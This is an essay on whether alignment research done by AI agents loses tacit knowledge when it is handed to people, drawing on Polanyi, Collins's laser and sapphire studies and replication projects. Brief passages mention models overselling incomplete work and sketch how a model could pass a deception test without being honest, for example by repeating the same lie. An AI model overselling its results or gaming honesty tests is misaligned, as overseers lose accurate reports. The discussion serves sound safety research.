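# Tacit knowledge and research taste in handing AI-produced alignment research to people

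## What can be lost when an AI hands its alignment research to people?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend, and to find out whether they do. Researchers train models out of habits such as lying or flattery, design tests that provoke bad behaviour under safe conditions, and look inside models for signs of hidden aims. People did almost all of this work until recently, but AI agents now do some of it. An agent is a model that can write and run code, look at the results and choose what to try next, often for hours without a person stepping in. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built a team of AARs from Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably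 Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had such agents try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, mostly in small models.

The main argument for having AI do alignment research is that time may be short. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that safely building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may take a huge amount of difficult work, that this work may have to be done very fast, and that human researchers are slow and scarce.

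Even as agents take on more of the work in automated alignment research, someone has to read the results and decide what they support. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches how such a research programme might run. Early on, agents optimise against metrics, generate test environments and monitor other models. People choose the targets, judge how far a result holds outside the experiment that produced it, and combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Later, agents invent the metrics and draft more of the assessments, and people act more like a funding body reading reports from its grantees.

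Interpreting results is unusually hard in alignment. Researchers can't safely test a dangerous model where it could do serious harm, so they rely on proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what these imply. That judgment is a fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and competent experts may disagree about it. Bowkis and colleagues note that later work in physics has often corrected errors of judgment. In alignment, however, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

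Here, a handoff means an AI system passing its research to the people who must use or judge it. (The word often means giving AI systems authority over decisions, which is a separate subject.) The system might hand over everything it wrote along the way, a polished paper, or only a finding, without the reasons, failed attempts and judgments that led to it. People who get only the finding may be able to do little with it except believe it or not.

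### Tacit knowledge and research taste

This worry is older than AI. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who also wrote philosophy, came to it by asking what scientists rely on in their work. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) held that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry, and that no firm rules settle whether a proposed solution is right. "We can know more than we can tell," from his book *The Tacit Dimension*, is his best-known formulation of the idea.

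A standard example of tacit knowledge is that people can recognise a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. Another is that they can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they keep their balance. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider must steer into the lean along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, but nobody learns to cycle by memorising this formula.

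Polanyi (1962) argued in *Tacit Knowing* that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words only because the pupil supplies, through effort and practice, what the instructions leave out. For example, a textbook of diagnosis lists the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi also made the broader claim that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because a reader always needs some unstated skill to connect a statement with the world.

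The sociologist Harry Collins showed how to look for tacit knowledge in a laboratory by studying scientists who tried to copy a laser and to repeat a measurement on sapphire crystals. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he defined it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been, set out" in formulas, diagrams or words. This definition includes much that could be written down but has not been. For machine learning, *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) defines tacit knowledge more narrowly still, as the decisions that a reader cannot determine from a paper alone but can recover from the code of neighbouring papers, from running the program, or from the habits of the wider community, such as a standard way of preparing data.

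Some of what is called tacit knowledge may not be knowledge. The philosopher Tim Thornton raises this objection in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* about Collins's early laser builders, who copied a short electrical lead without anyone knowing that its length mattered. Similarly, a line in an AI agent's code can be essential to a result even though the agent never identified it as important, and questioning the agent will not then reveal it.

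Research taste is judgment about which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and how to read their results, before the outcome is known. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) uses the term for judging which experiments are worth running, while *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes choosing what to read and which methods to try. Taste and tacit knowledge overlap but are not the same. A researcher can often give a good reason for dropping a line of work, but at other times has only a feeling that it will go nowhere. Either way, published findings seldom mention the dropped work.

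### The argument and its premises

With these terms the argument fits in three lines.

1. Research depends on knowledge that reports of it leave out.
2. Extending a result, adapting it to new conditions and criticising it all draw on that knowledge.
3. Therefore people who receive a bare result do these three things unreliably.

Lines 1 and 2 are both empirical, and either could be false while the other is true. Human science provides considerable support for line 1. According to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), publishing favours conclusions over process and positive results over negative ones. Laboratory know-how, such as which reagents behave differently from one supplier to the next, also rarely reaches print. But these are habits of human institutions, and an AI agent has no page limit or career to protect, although Bowkis and colleagues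 point out that current models do sometimes oversell incomplete work. Line 1 therefore needs separate evidence when an AI did the research.

Line 2 may be true for one of the three tasks but false for another. People who use statistical software correctly apply methods every day without knowing how they were discovered. Changing such a method, or finding where it fails, requires more of them.

The argument also has a gap, because line 3 follows from the premises only if the recipients cannot get the missing knowledge elsewhere. They could draw on their own training in the field, rerun the experiment, or question the agent. Whether those sources are good enough is again an empirical question, and much of the disagreement depends on it. Polanyi's general claim that all understanding rests on something tacit cannot settle the question, because it applies equally to every successful reading of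 a paper. What matters is whether particular readers already have the knowledge that a particular paper takes for granted. A more direct approach is to test line 3 itself by giving people only the results and seeing what they manage to do.

### An example: a training method against deception

Suppose an agent reports that it further trained a model on 3,000 of the model's own answers, chosen by a simple rule. The model has 2 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), which is small by present standards. The agent also reports that the share of deceptive answers on a test of deception fell from 40% to 12%, while scores in mathematics and general knowledge did not change.

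To test a model for deception, the tester first asks a factual question neutrally to find out what the model takes to be true, then asks it again under some pressure to lie, such as an instruction to protect a company's reputation. The second answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the first. The report gives only the training recipe and the two percentages. The case is invented, but Chen and colleagues describe a real counterpart, an AAR method that made a 2-billion-parameter model less deceptive and also worked on a 9-billion-parameter model.

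A researcher who wants to build on the method has to know which part of it produces the result. If the selection rule keeps only answers longer than 40 words, for example, the agent may have tried shorter ones and found that the model began refusing every question, or 40 may have been the first number it tried, and the recipe doesn't show which. It would also help to know that the agent once doubled the training data and got a worse score, and how much the score changes when the same training is repeated from a different random start. If it changes by ten points, a later drop from 12% to 8% is weak evidence of improvement. The researcher can make up for these gaps by rerunning the method with one part removed at a time, and on a model this small each run might take half an hour, so the main loss here is time.

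Each run on a much larger model is expensive, so people applying the method there have to replace some trial and error with an understanding of why it worked. The small model's lies might be short and clumsy, so that length happens to separate them from its honest answers. A larger model can lie fluently and at length, and the 40-word rule would then select polished lies as training material. An agent that had read hundreds of the small model's answers might have recorded why the rule worked, or it might equally have kept the rule because the score went up. Wen and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice. Their AARs' ideas tended to exploit features of the models and data on which the agents had developed them, and one of the best ideas produced no gain beyond noise in a trial at production scale. The deception method of Chen and colleagues did carry over to a larger model, but a small-scale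 result alone gives the recipient little basis for predicting when a method will do so.

A critic may also doubt that the deception test measured the right thing. The percentage falls if the model becomes more honest, but it also falls if the model learns to repeat whatever it said first, to answer the neutral question so vaguely that nothing later can contradict it, or to refuse under pressure, provided that the scoring treats a refusal as honest. A model that tells the same lie both times passes the test. To decide among these explanations, a critic needs the transcripts, the scoring rule for refusals, and some idea of what the agent noticed and set aside, such as a second test on which the method had no effect. Rerunning the experiment and scoring it on the same test doesn't help, because the critic doubts the test itself.

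The critic also needs taste to judge which suspicions deserve a new experiment, but that taste doesn't have to come from the agent. An outsider who never shared the agent's assumptions may question them more readily. The lost background could therefore matter less for criticism than the argument implies, as long as the outsider can see the transcripts.

### Three ways the knowledge can be missing

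The complaint that a report leaves knowledge out can describe three different situations, and each calls for its own remedy.

Perhaps nobody ever wrote the knowledge down. In the example, the agent might have passed over a dozen kinds of training data at the start without noting any of them. Collins describes two ways this happens among people. An experimenter may not realise that something they do is important. Or the experimenter and a visitor may be focused on different variables, so one doesn't think to mention a detail and the other doesn't ask about it. The remedy is to get the knowledge into words, by having the agent note its reasons as it works, by questioning it afterwards, or by varying one detail at a time until it becomes clear which ones matter. Agents have an advantage here because, as Wen and colleagues point out, AARs record every negative result and dead end by default,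 whereas human researchers typically publish only what worked. But a log of actions can still omit reasons, such as why the agent set the threshold at 40 words.

In other cases the knowledge is written down but doesn't reach the recipient. The research record, which is everything written down during the work, including code, logs, notes, failed runs and reasoning text, may be complete while the recipient gets only a four-page summary. Collins calls the human version concealed knowledge, meaning tricks of the trade that scientists keep to themselves or that journals have no room for. More is left behind when AI does the research. Sessions between researchers and agents now record every failure, configuration choice and design change as text, but according to *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), no protocol preserves that text as a research output in its own right.

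Handing over the full record helps in this situation, and there is some evidence that it can be enough. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recounts a 2016 experiment in which researchers trained a machine-learning model on unpublished records of failed attempts at chemical synthesis. The model then outdid experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. It extracted useful knowledge from the failures without any time at the bench, but it could also get through a large archive easily, whereas people struggle with the volume. The agents of Chen and colleagues proposed 1,601 methods, far more than anyone could check by rerunning them, so each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before training began. Any such selection from the record again leaves something out.

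The last possibility, and the one that most interested Polanyi, is that nobody can write the knowledge down. Collins treats this kind as the most contentious, since some philosophers expect science to explain every human ability eventually. An agent might choose good experiments using patterns in its parameters that neither it nor anyone else can put into words. The results so far give little evidence of this. Wen and colleagues could understand their AARs' ideas, and understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have, though they expect harder cases if training rewards only outcomes. Even when an idea is understandable, the judgment behind it may still be impossible to put into words.

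Whether words are enough also depends on who receives them. Thornton's *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes Collins's remark that a robot with much faster reactions than a person's might ride a bicycle by following Polanyi's formula. Likewise, an agent's notes could be sufficient for another agent but useless to a person.

People would have to acquire this kind of knowledge through practice, because more documentation will not convey it. They could, for example, work alongside an agent, predict its choices and find out where they were wrong, much as medical students learn on the ward. They may also need new concepts. The interpretability researcher Been Kim argues in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* that machines may know things no one has yet described in language people understand, and that people should respond by expanding their own knowledge. Collins adds that people can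 get around the difficulty by packaging a procedure so that its users no longer need the skill. A team with a packaged version of the deception method could run it on a new model right away, but would be no better able to judge whether to trust the test.

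## What did studies of laser building and crystal measurement find?

Harry Collins's studies of laser building and sapphire measurement are the best-known evidence that research depends on knowledge missing from its reports. In both, physicists were trying to repeat work that others had already done and published. It was fairly easy to tell whether an attempt had succeeded, so Collins could compare what the physicists had read, and whom they had met, with what they could do.

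### Building the TEA laser

In the late 1960s physicists wanted more power from gas lasers, and one way to get it was to raise the gas pressure. The current has to spread evenly through the gas, but at higher pressures it tends to collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the tube, which kept the voltage manageable. After two years of secrecy, it announced the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, early in 1970. At the time, no other laboratory had got much beyond half an atmosphere.

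The TEA laser was small and fairly cheap. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, estimated that the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and that anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He found them by asking each one for the names of others. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and checked grant applications and citations, but found no more. He interviewed people at all seven, usually with a tour of the laboratory, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

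The test of whether knowledge had passed from one laboratory to another was whether the second laboratory's laser worked. The result was hard to dispute, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Apart from the Canadian inventors, the laboratories he studied learned to build it through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between them. Of the twelve transfers he mapped, four involved someone spending a long period at another laboratory. He did not rule out that a group could reinvent the laser by itself, and a British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with an improved version.

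One British laboratory found it impossible to machine the electrodes for that improved version. The source laboratory had supplied equations for their shape and given the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Besides the equations, the first laboratory needed to know how much error the laser would tolerate, and the source laboratory had misled it about this, apparently unintentionally.

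In other cases the builders did not know what they were leaving out. One of the laser's developers had four conflicting theories of how it worked. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory reported that only previous experience had made it possible to see why another laboratory's laser worked. Its success depended on the transformer's inductance (opposition to changes in current), which people then thought insignificant.

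The short electrical lead that builders copied without understanding it is a similar case. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect, but not how far apart they are. Collins told Physics Today that someone working from a diagram would naturally put the capacitor, a big heavy object, on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode would then be too long, its inductance would be too high, and the laser wouldn't work. Visitors to a laboratory with a working laser had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one too.

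The choice of informant also mattered. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed. His later book *Changing Order* (1985) reports more generally that no scientist succeeded when the informant was a "middle man" of this kind. Even with an informant who had built a working laser, learners were unlikely to succeed without extended contact, and some never did. They also couldn't tell whether they had learned enough until they tried the laser. Two failures are weak evidence for a rule about middle men, particularly when people with better informants failed as well. If the rule holds, it is a problem for handoffs in which someone who supervised an AI agent explains its work to colleagues, because the supervisor knows the details but hasn't done the research.

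In a conversation between Fetz and Collins, Collins called the laser study "a very clean result" because everyone with a working laser had spent time with others who had one, and those whose lasers did not work had not. In the original paper, contact may have been necessary for these laboratories, but it was far from sufficient. Laboratories often failed after a visit and had to go back or telephone again, and the diagram of who learned from whom leaves out unproductive visits. One British group, which entered the field too late for the sample, built what looked to its members like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

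The quality of the written sources is also in some doubt. Collins told Physics Today that the journals had very good information on how to build the laser. In 1974, however, he wrote that the early articles were little more than priority claims, and some of the scientists he interviewed thought them more misleading than helpful. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Competition also limited what scientists told each other. Some answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing, so the visitor learned only what he thought to ask about. The failures of 1970 and 1971 therefore occurred partly because skill is hard to write down and partly because people chose not to write it down, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

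A better test of whether written instructions are enough to build a laser was under way when the paper went to press. Collins describes an American university laboratory that had set out to build one from an unusually detailed article, which included scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making the cutting tool. The laboratory began by telephoning the article's authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would end, but even if it succeeded, it would no longer count as a case of building from written sources alone.

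### Measuring the Q of sapphire

A crystal rings when something strikes it, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. Q is 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle. If the crystal vibrates f times a second, the amplitude falls to about 37% of its starting value in Q/(πf) seconds. The small sapphire cylinders in this study vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the amplitude would take about 13 minutes to fall that far with a Q of 10⁸ and less than three minutes with a Q of 2×10⁷.

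Physicists planning the next gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material with a very high quality factor (Q). Heat makes such a mirror vibrate within a narrow band of frequencies, so the vibration is less likely to hide a signal. Sapphire looked like the best candidate. For about 20 years, a team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had been reporting Q values of up to 4×10⁸ at room temperature. According to Collins, groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match these values, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5×10⁷.

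To measure the Q of a crystal cylinder, the experimenter hangs it in a loop of thread or wire around its middle, clamps the ends of the loop above it, and pumps the air out of the chamber. An electric field sets the crystal ringing, and a laser tracks the movement of one end as the vibration dies away. Everything that touches the crystal drains energy from it. The thread takes energy if it vibrates at a similar frequency, and friction takes more under the thread, in the clamp and in the remaining air. A poor set-up therefore gives a Q that is too low, and the experimenter cannot easily tell whether a low Q comes from the set-up or the crystal.

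In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow to learn the technique. Soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of Russian sapphire behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group tried twenty different suspensions on it, each at several pressures, without getting a Q above about 2×10⁷. When they wrote to him about the results, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had told them.

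Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. He and the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, and in mid-June they measured a Q of over 10⁸, the first measurement that high in the West. They got a similar result from American-grown sapphire, which ended the suspicion that Moscow had succeeded only because of special crystals. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

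Several things had changed in the meantime. Glasgow had been hanging its crystals on steel piano wire, whereas Checkhov supplied and used very fine Chinese silk thread. Silk compresses a little, which the leader of the Glasgow team thought made the clamp less critical. Polished tungsten wire could perhaps double the Q but was much harder to clamp, so Checkhov kept it for final measurements. He also used very short threads, which were less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal. Glasgow had been pumping out air for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved that time, accepting a worse vacuum in the exploratory runs because they would still show most of what the team needed to learn.

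The amount of grease on the thread was critical. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One way to grease the thread was to hang the crystal first in a thicker thread wiped with lard, which left a thin ring of grease for the fine thread to sit in. The other was to run the fine thread across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. Only some people had suitable skin, and the Glasgow notebooks came to record whose grease was on which thread.

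Some of this was already in print. The Moscow group's book *Systems with Small Dissipation*, published in English in 1985, says that a fatty film such as pork fat between thread and crystal is important. It also has a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins points out that a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing. The Glasgow group did not know how much each of these details mattered or how much trouble to take over them.

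Researchers could also achieve a high quality factor without personal contact. Collins mentions that an Australian group reported an independent repeat with tungsten wire in July 1999, weeks after Glasgow's success. In *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, Locke, Tobar and Ivanov describe how physicists at the University of Western Australia reached a quality factor of 1.4×10⁸ at room temperature with a loop of niobium wire. They used the Moscow book's equation for the energy lost through the suspension, in which the loss depends on the wire's length *l* through a term in cos(2*l*ω/*v*), where ω is the crystal's angular frequency and *v* is the speed of waves along the wire. The loss peaks when *l* is a whole number of half-wavelengths and is small about midway between those lengths.

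Locke and colleagues found that, with a clean crystal, lengthening the wire from 35.5 to 37.5 millimetres raised the measured Q from 10⁷ to 10⁸, and another half a millimetre brought it back down to 2.9×10⁷. They also found that a thin layer of grease raised Q by a factor of between 1.5 and 5.5, with the smallest gain at the best wire length. Physics papers don't normally mention visits, so they may have had help from Moscow that their paper leaves out. Either way, later readers can look up in a table what the Glasgow group had learned by watching.

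Repeating the measurement did not settle whether sapphire would make a good mirror. *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (Mitrofanov, Chao and colleagues, 2015) explains that room-temperature detectors do not use sapphire because it expands a good deal when heated. Uneven strain in the crystal creates temperature differences, and the resulting heat flow dissipates energy, which produces noise. This loss is negligible in the lengthwise vibration used to measure Q, so even a perfect repeat of the Moscow experiment would have missed it. Cooling reduces the effect, and the Japanese detector KAGRA, which runs at very low temperatures, does use sapphire. The Moscow group itself discovered sapphire's drawbacks as a mirror material, news that other physicists called "the Braginsky bombshell", according to Collins.

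### Trust before a successful repeat

After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists believed the Russian results, although they had not seen a high Q there. They kept believing through months of failure at home, even after learning that they had been testing the wrong piece of sapphire. Collins remarks that, for a claimed paranormal effect, a run of events like this would almost count as disproof.

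When he pressed the Glasgow leader for a reason, the leader mostly described watching Checkhov at the apparatus. Checkhov would suggest a small change and the reading would improve, or he would warn that another change would make it worse, and it did. The group also saw how carefully he worked. They had better-known reasons for belief as well. A high Q contradicted no law of physics, and few mistakes could produce one, because energy can leak out of the crystal in many ways while hardly anything can feed it in at exactly the right frequency. But cheating would have been easy, for example by putting a false time-scale on the record, and to rule that out the group relied on its judgment of the people.

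Collins concludes that trust leads to successful repetition, and the reverse, because a team that doubts a difficult result will stop trying too soon. This seems right for Glasgow, but Glasgow succeeded, and a team that trusted a mistaken colleague could have lost the same year. Glasgow's trust was based not only on an impression of Checkhov's character but also on his many small predictions, which the group could check on its own equipment. People who receive research from an AI agent could ask it for similar predictions and check them, which would give much stronger evidence than the apparent care in a well-written report.

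### Five kinds of tacit knowledge

For the sapphire study, Collins listed five kinds of knowledge that people pass on through personal contact. The list also fits the laser episodes.

| Kind | Why it goes unsaid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The experimenter keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it | Laser builders answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing |
| Mismatched salience | The two sides pay attention to different variables, so one doesn't mention a detail and the other doesn't ask | Glasgow chose thread lengths to match a full-scale detector, while Moscow chose them to avoid wasted runs |
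| Ostensive | Words and pictures cannot convey it, but pointing, demonstrating or feeling can | How much grease to leave on the crystal |
| Unrecognised | The experimenter does something without realising that it matters, and the visitor copies it | The short lead in the TEA laser |
| Uncognised | People can do it without knowing how, and others learn it only by apprenticeship and unconscious imitation | None in the sapphire study; Collins's standard example is speaking one's native language grammatically |

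These kinds of tacit knowledge overlap. Collins puts applying grease under mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognised knowledge, and admits that social science is untidy. A detail can also move from one kind to another. Once someone measures the effect of a lead's inductance, that effect is no longer unrecognised, and the next article can give the lead's length.

The electrodes fit none of the five very well. The recipients had picked up a false belief about tolerances along with the equations, and knowing more of the source laboratory's background would not have helped them unless someone there had tried a cruder shape.

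Philosophers and sociologists have also objected to the boundaries of the idea. In a later book Collins divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* notes he ranks from least to most resistant to being made explicit. Relational knowledge, which includes secrets, is what people could explain but haven't because of their relationships with one another. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that cases like these show that the line between tacit and explicit is ambiguous. A scientist who keeps a trick from a rival knows it explicitly, and only the rival doesn't know it. For someone receiving research, this matters mainly in practice, because one honest answer can reveal a secret, whereas the feel for grease took weeks to acquire.

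### A short statement of how hard the work was

The Glasgow physicists said the main thing they had learned was patience. Before Checkhov came, they would have been tempted to accept a value of Q if several runs in a morning agreed on it. He would go on for days, changing one thing after another by tiny amounts. A reader who does not know that a measurement takes this long will give up early and may conclude that the original was wrong. A physicist similarly told Collins that the helium-neon laser took so much patience to line up that nobody would believe it could work without already knowing that it did.

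Collins therefore proposed that papers include a "second order measure of skill", which he had developed earlier with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone. This is a brief account of how many attempts the result took at first and how many it takes now. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and around 165 runs of about a day each, while a new sample now takes around seven runs of two hours, with a range of roughly one to 13. Readers can learn from this that a week of failure is normal at the start, and that the work gets much faster but never becomes entirely reliable. Collins accepts that scientists would be reluctant to include such an account, because by current conventions it would look like weakness.

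A program could count an AI agent's runs from its log, but the count would have to be interpreted differently than in the sapphire experiment. There, almost every error lowers Q, so the highest value from many attempts is usually the best estimate. Machine learning scores vary by chance in both directions, so if an agent tries 165 versions of a training method and reports the best one, part of the apparent gain is probably luck. The number of attempts is then a reason to doubt the result as well as a guide to how long to persist.

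### How far the findings reach

Collins called TEA lasers "untypically suitable" for illustrating his argument. The field was new, so the scientists had not learned the necessary skills as students. The work was also experimental, so the skill showed in visible objects. Seven laboratories in one country and a single exchange between Moscow and Glasgow cannot show how often written reports fail in science generally. Large replication projects are a better guide to that.

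Neither study separates the effects of personal contact from the effects of what came with it. Nearly every laser laboratory preferred to give information to people who could give something in return, so the laboratories with the best contacts may also have been more capable. In the sapphire case, the visits brought silk thread as well as knowledge, and the second visit also brought a new crystal and 90 hours of concentrated work. Nobody made the obvious comparison of sending another group the thread and detailed instructions without Checkhov.

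Much of the evidence is also retrospective. Collins interviewed the laser builders fairly soon after the main events, but he argued in the same paper that scientists often forget or never notice where their ideas came from. He therefore asked about visible differences between the lasers. In the sapphire study, he watched some of the Glasgow runs in 1999, but his account of the previous year depends on what the physicists told him.

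Both studies needed an outcome that everyone could recognise. Collins had planned to compare the laser builders with physicists searching for gravitational waves, he told Physics Today, but realised in 1972 that he could not say which of the detectors worked. The physicists themselves disagreed about this, and nobody knew whether a good detector should be detecting anything. He decided that scientists settle such disputes by something closer to social agreement than to the transfer of information. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension between this view and the realism behind Collins's work on tacit knowledge, which assumes that a skill has either been passed on or not. Asking whether a deception test really measures honesty is much more like asking whether a gravitational-wave detector works than asking whether a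 laser works.

Much of what the Glasgow group learned was how to handle thread and grease, and research done entirely in code has no equivalent. A recipient can also copy a program exactly, which the physicists could not do with their equipment. The copy includes every detail whose importance nobody has noticed, just as some builders got the short lead right by copying a laser that worked. An exact copy is enough to rerun the experiment but not to adapt it. Some of Checkhov's lessons had little to do with manual skill. He made quick, rough runs first and saved the slow, accurate ones for the end, and he did not trust a number merely because it had stayed the same all morning. People who train models have to make similar decisions.

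Collins argued in *The TEA Set* that his conclusion held for theoretical work too, because all knowledge, however pure, rests partly on rules that people follow without stating them. A pupil who learns to solve equations can list the steps, such as changing the sign of a term that moves to the other side. But the pupil must also know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, that it keeps its value throughout one equation and may have another in the next, and that a capital X sometimes means something different. Any list of such rules soon turns into a list of every way people have used *x*, which cannot tell anyone how to use it next time. Nor does it make sense to say that a teacher taught someone to use symbols in a particular week, as it would for equations.

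Collins knew of several studies in which theorists said they got little from informal channels, and replied that people can be unaware of where their knowledge comes from. That may be true, but it makes his claim very hard to test. The algebra example, like Polanyi's general claim, does not show that readers lack the knowledge they need, since anyone who opens a mathematics journal learned to use *x* years ago. The sapphire study gives a similar reason for caution. Collins found that no uncognised knowledge had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, and explained this by saying that both groups already shared the language of science. He expected differences in uncognised knowledge to appear only between people with very different scientific views of the world.

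## How far does missing know-how explain failed replications?

Two large replication projects, one in cancer biology and one in psychology, test the know-how explanation more widely than Collins's case studies could, and they lead to rather different answers.

### Repeating 193 cancer experiments

In 2013 the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published from 2010 to 2012. The team wrote detailed protocols for each paper, which had to pass peer review at the journal eLife before laboratory work could begin. The journal always invited the original authors to review them too. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes how the process went.

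The team could not design any of the 193 experiments from the paper alone. Seventeen needed few clarifications from the original authors, 77 needed some, 60 moderate, 29 strong and 10 extreme. Even when the team needed few clarifications, it might lack catalogue numbers for the reagents or the density at which to grow the cells. In an extreme case, the authors had not reported how many cells they injected into each mouse, how they did it, or on which days they took measurements. For 68% of the experiments, the team never obtained any original data, not even summary figures.

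The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. For 32%, they were no help at all or did not reply. One response to a request for protocol details was that "a standard procedure was used". Helpfulness was only weakly correlated with how much clarification the replication team needed (−0.20).

Protocols for 87 experiments passed peer review, and the laboratories started 76 of the experiments. By then the team had full written instructions, checked by experts, and often the original materials. Yet only 25 of the 76 ran without changes to the protocol, and the team made all the necessary changes in only 21 of the other 51. It completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, at about $53,000 per experiment.

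Some of the laboratory problems could be solved. In one experiment, tumour cells that should have glowed inside living mice did not, although the disease was progressing. The team selected brighter cells and ran a pilot study to find the right timing. In another experiment, the plan required at least 80% of the cells to show activity from an added gene. The team tried new cells, new DNA and advice from the original authors but never reached that level, and it stopped without testing the original claim.

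Most of the details missing from the papers, such as a catalogue number, a cell count or a date, would have taken the authors a line or two to write. This knowledge existed but didn't reach the reader. The problems that came up later, during the experiments, look more like Collins's unrecognised knowledge. Errington and colleagues allow for that explanation, but also for the possibility that the original procedure never worked as reported, or that the new laboratory made a mistake nobody noticed.

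The team completed only 50 of the 193 experiments, in good part because of cost and paperwork, so 50 out of 193 is not a replication rate. In one case, a legal agreement for sharing a piece of DNA was still incomplete after more than a year, and the team had to make the DNA itself. The project is strong evidence that papers in this field omit details needed to repeat the work, but much weaker evidence about why completed repeats often disagreed with the originals. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington and colleagues cover 158 effects from the 50 completed experiments and report that the repeats frequently gave weaker or inconsistent evidence. Lost know-how could explain that, but so could original results that were partly due to luck.

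### Expert advice in psychology

Psychologists have tested the know-how explanation directly. The earlier Reproducibility Project: Psychology had reported in 2015 that many published findings did not replicate. Critics, including Gilbert and colleagues (2016), replied that the replicators had ignored expert advice and used too few participants.

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) revisited ten of those replications in which the original authors had objected to the design before data collection. Only one of the ten had found a statistically significant effect. If missing expertise explains failed replications anywhere in psychology, it should explain these. The team revised each protocol, put it through formal peer review, and ran both the earlier and revised versions in three to nine laboratories per study. The median study had about 1,280 participants in total.

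Ebersole and colleagues expressed every effect as a correlation, *r*, for which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Test of the ten effects | Median *r* |
|---|---|
| Original studies | .37 |
| Replications in the 2015 project | .11 |
| The same protocols, run again in several laboratories | .04 |
| Protocols revised with expert review | .05 |

Effect sizes under the two protocols differed by .002 or .014, depending on the method of analysis. The original median effect accounts for about 14% of the variation (the square of *r*), and the median under the revised protocols accounts for a quarter of 1%. When Ebersole and colleagues combined all the evidence, including the original studies, the median effect was .07, and the effects were on average 78% smaller than the originals.

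Small samples can't explain why a typical replication failed. Even half of its 1,280 participants would give about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .11, less than a third of the median in the original studies. The original studies more likely overestimated their effects, as tends to happen when journals prefer striking results.

Collins could object that peer review passes on only what experts can put into words, and that the missing skill was the kind people learn by visiting a lab. But these authors had complained about particular designs, so the objection holds only if expert reviewers left out almost everything that mattered when they had the chance to correct those designs. A better reservation is that ten studies is a small sample, and a median near zero could hide one protocol that the experts did improve.

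Missing know-how is therefore a good explanation when a team cannot get an experiment to run, but a poor one, at least for these ten studies, when the experiment ran properly and gave a much smaller effect.

### The experimenters' regress

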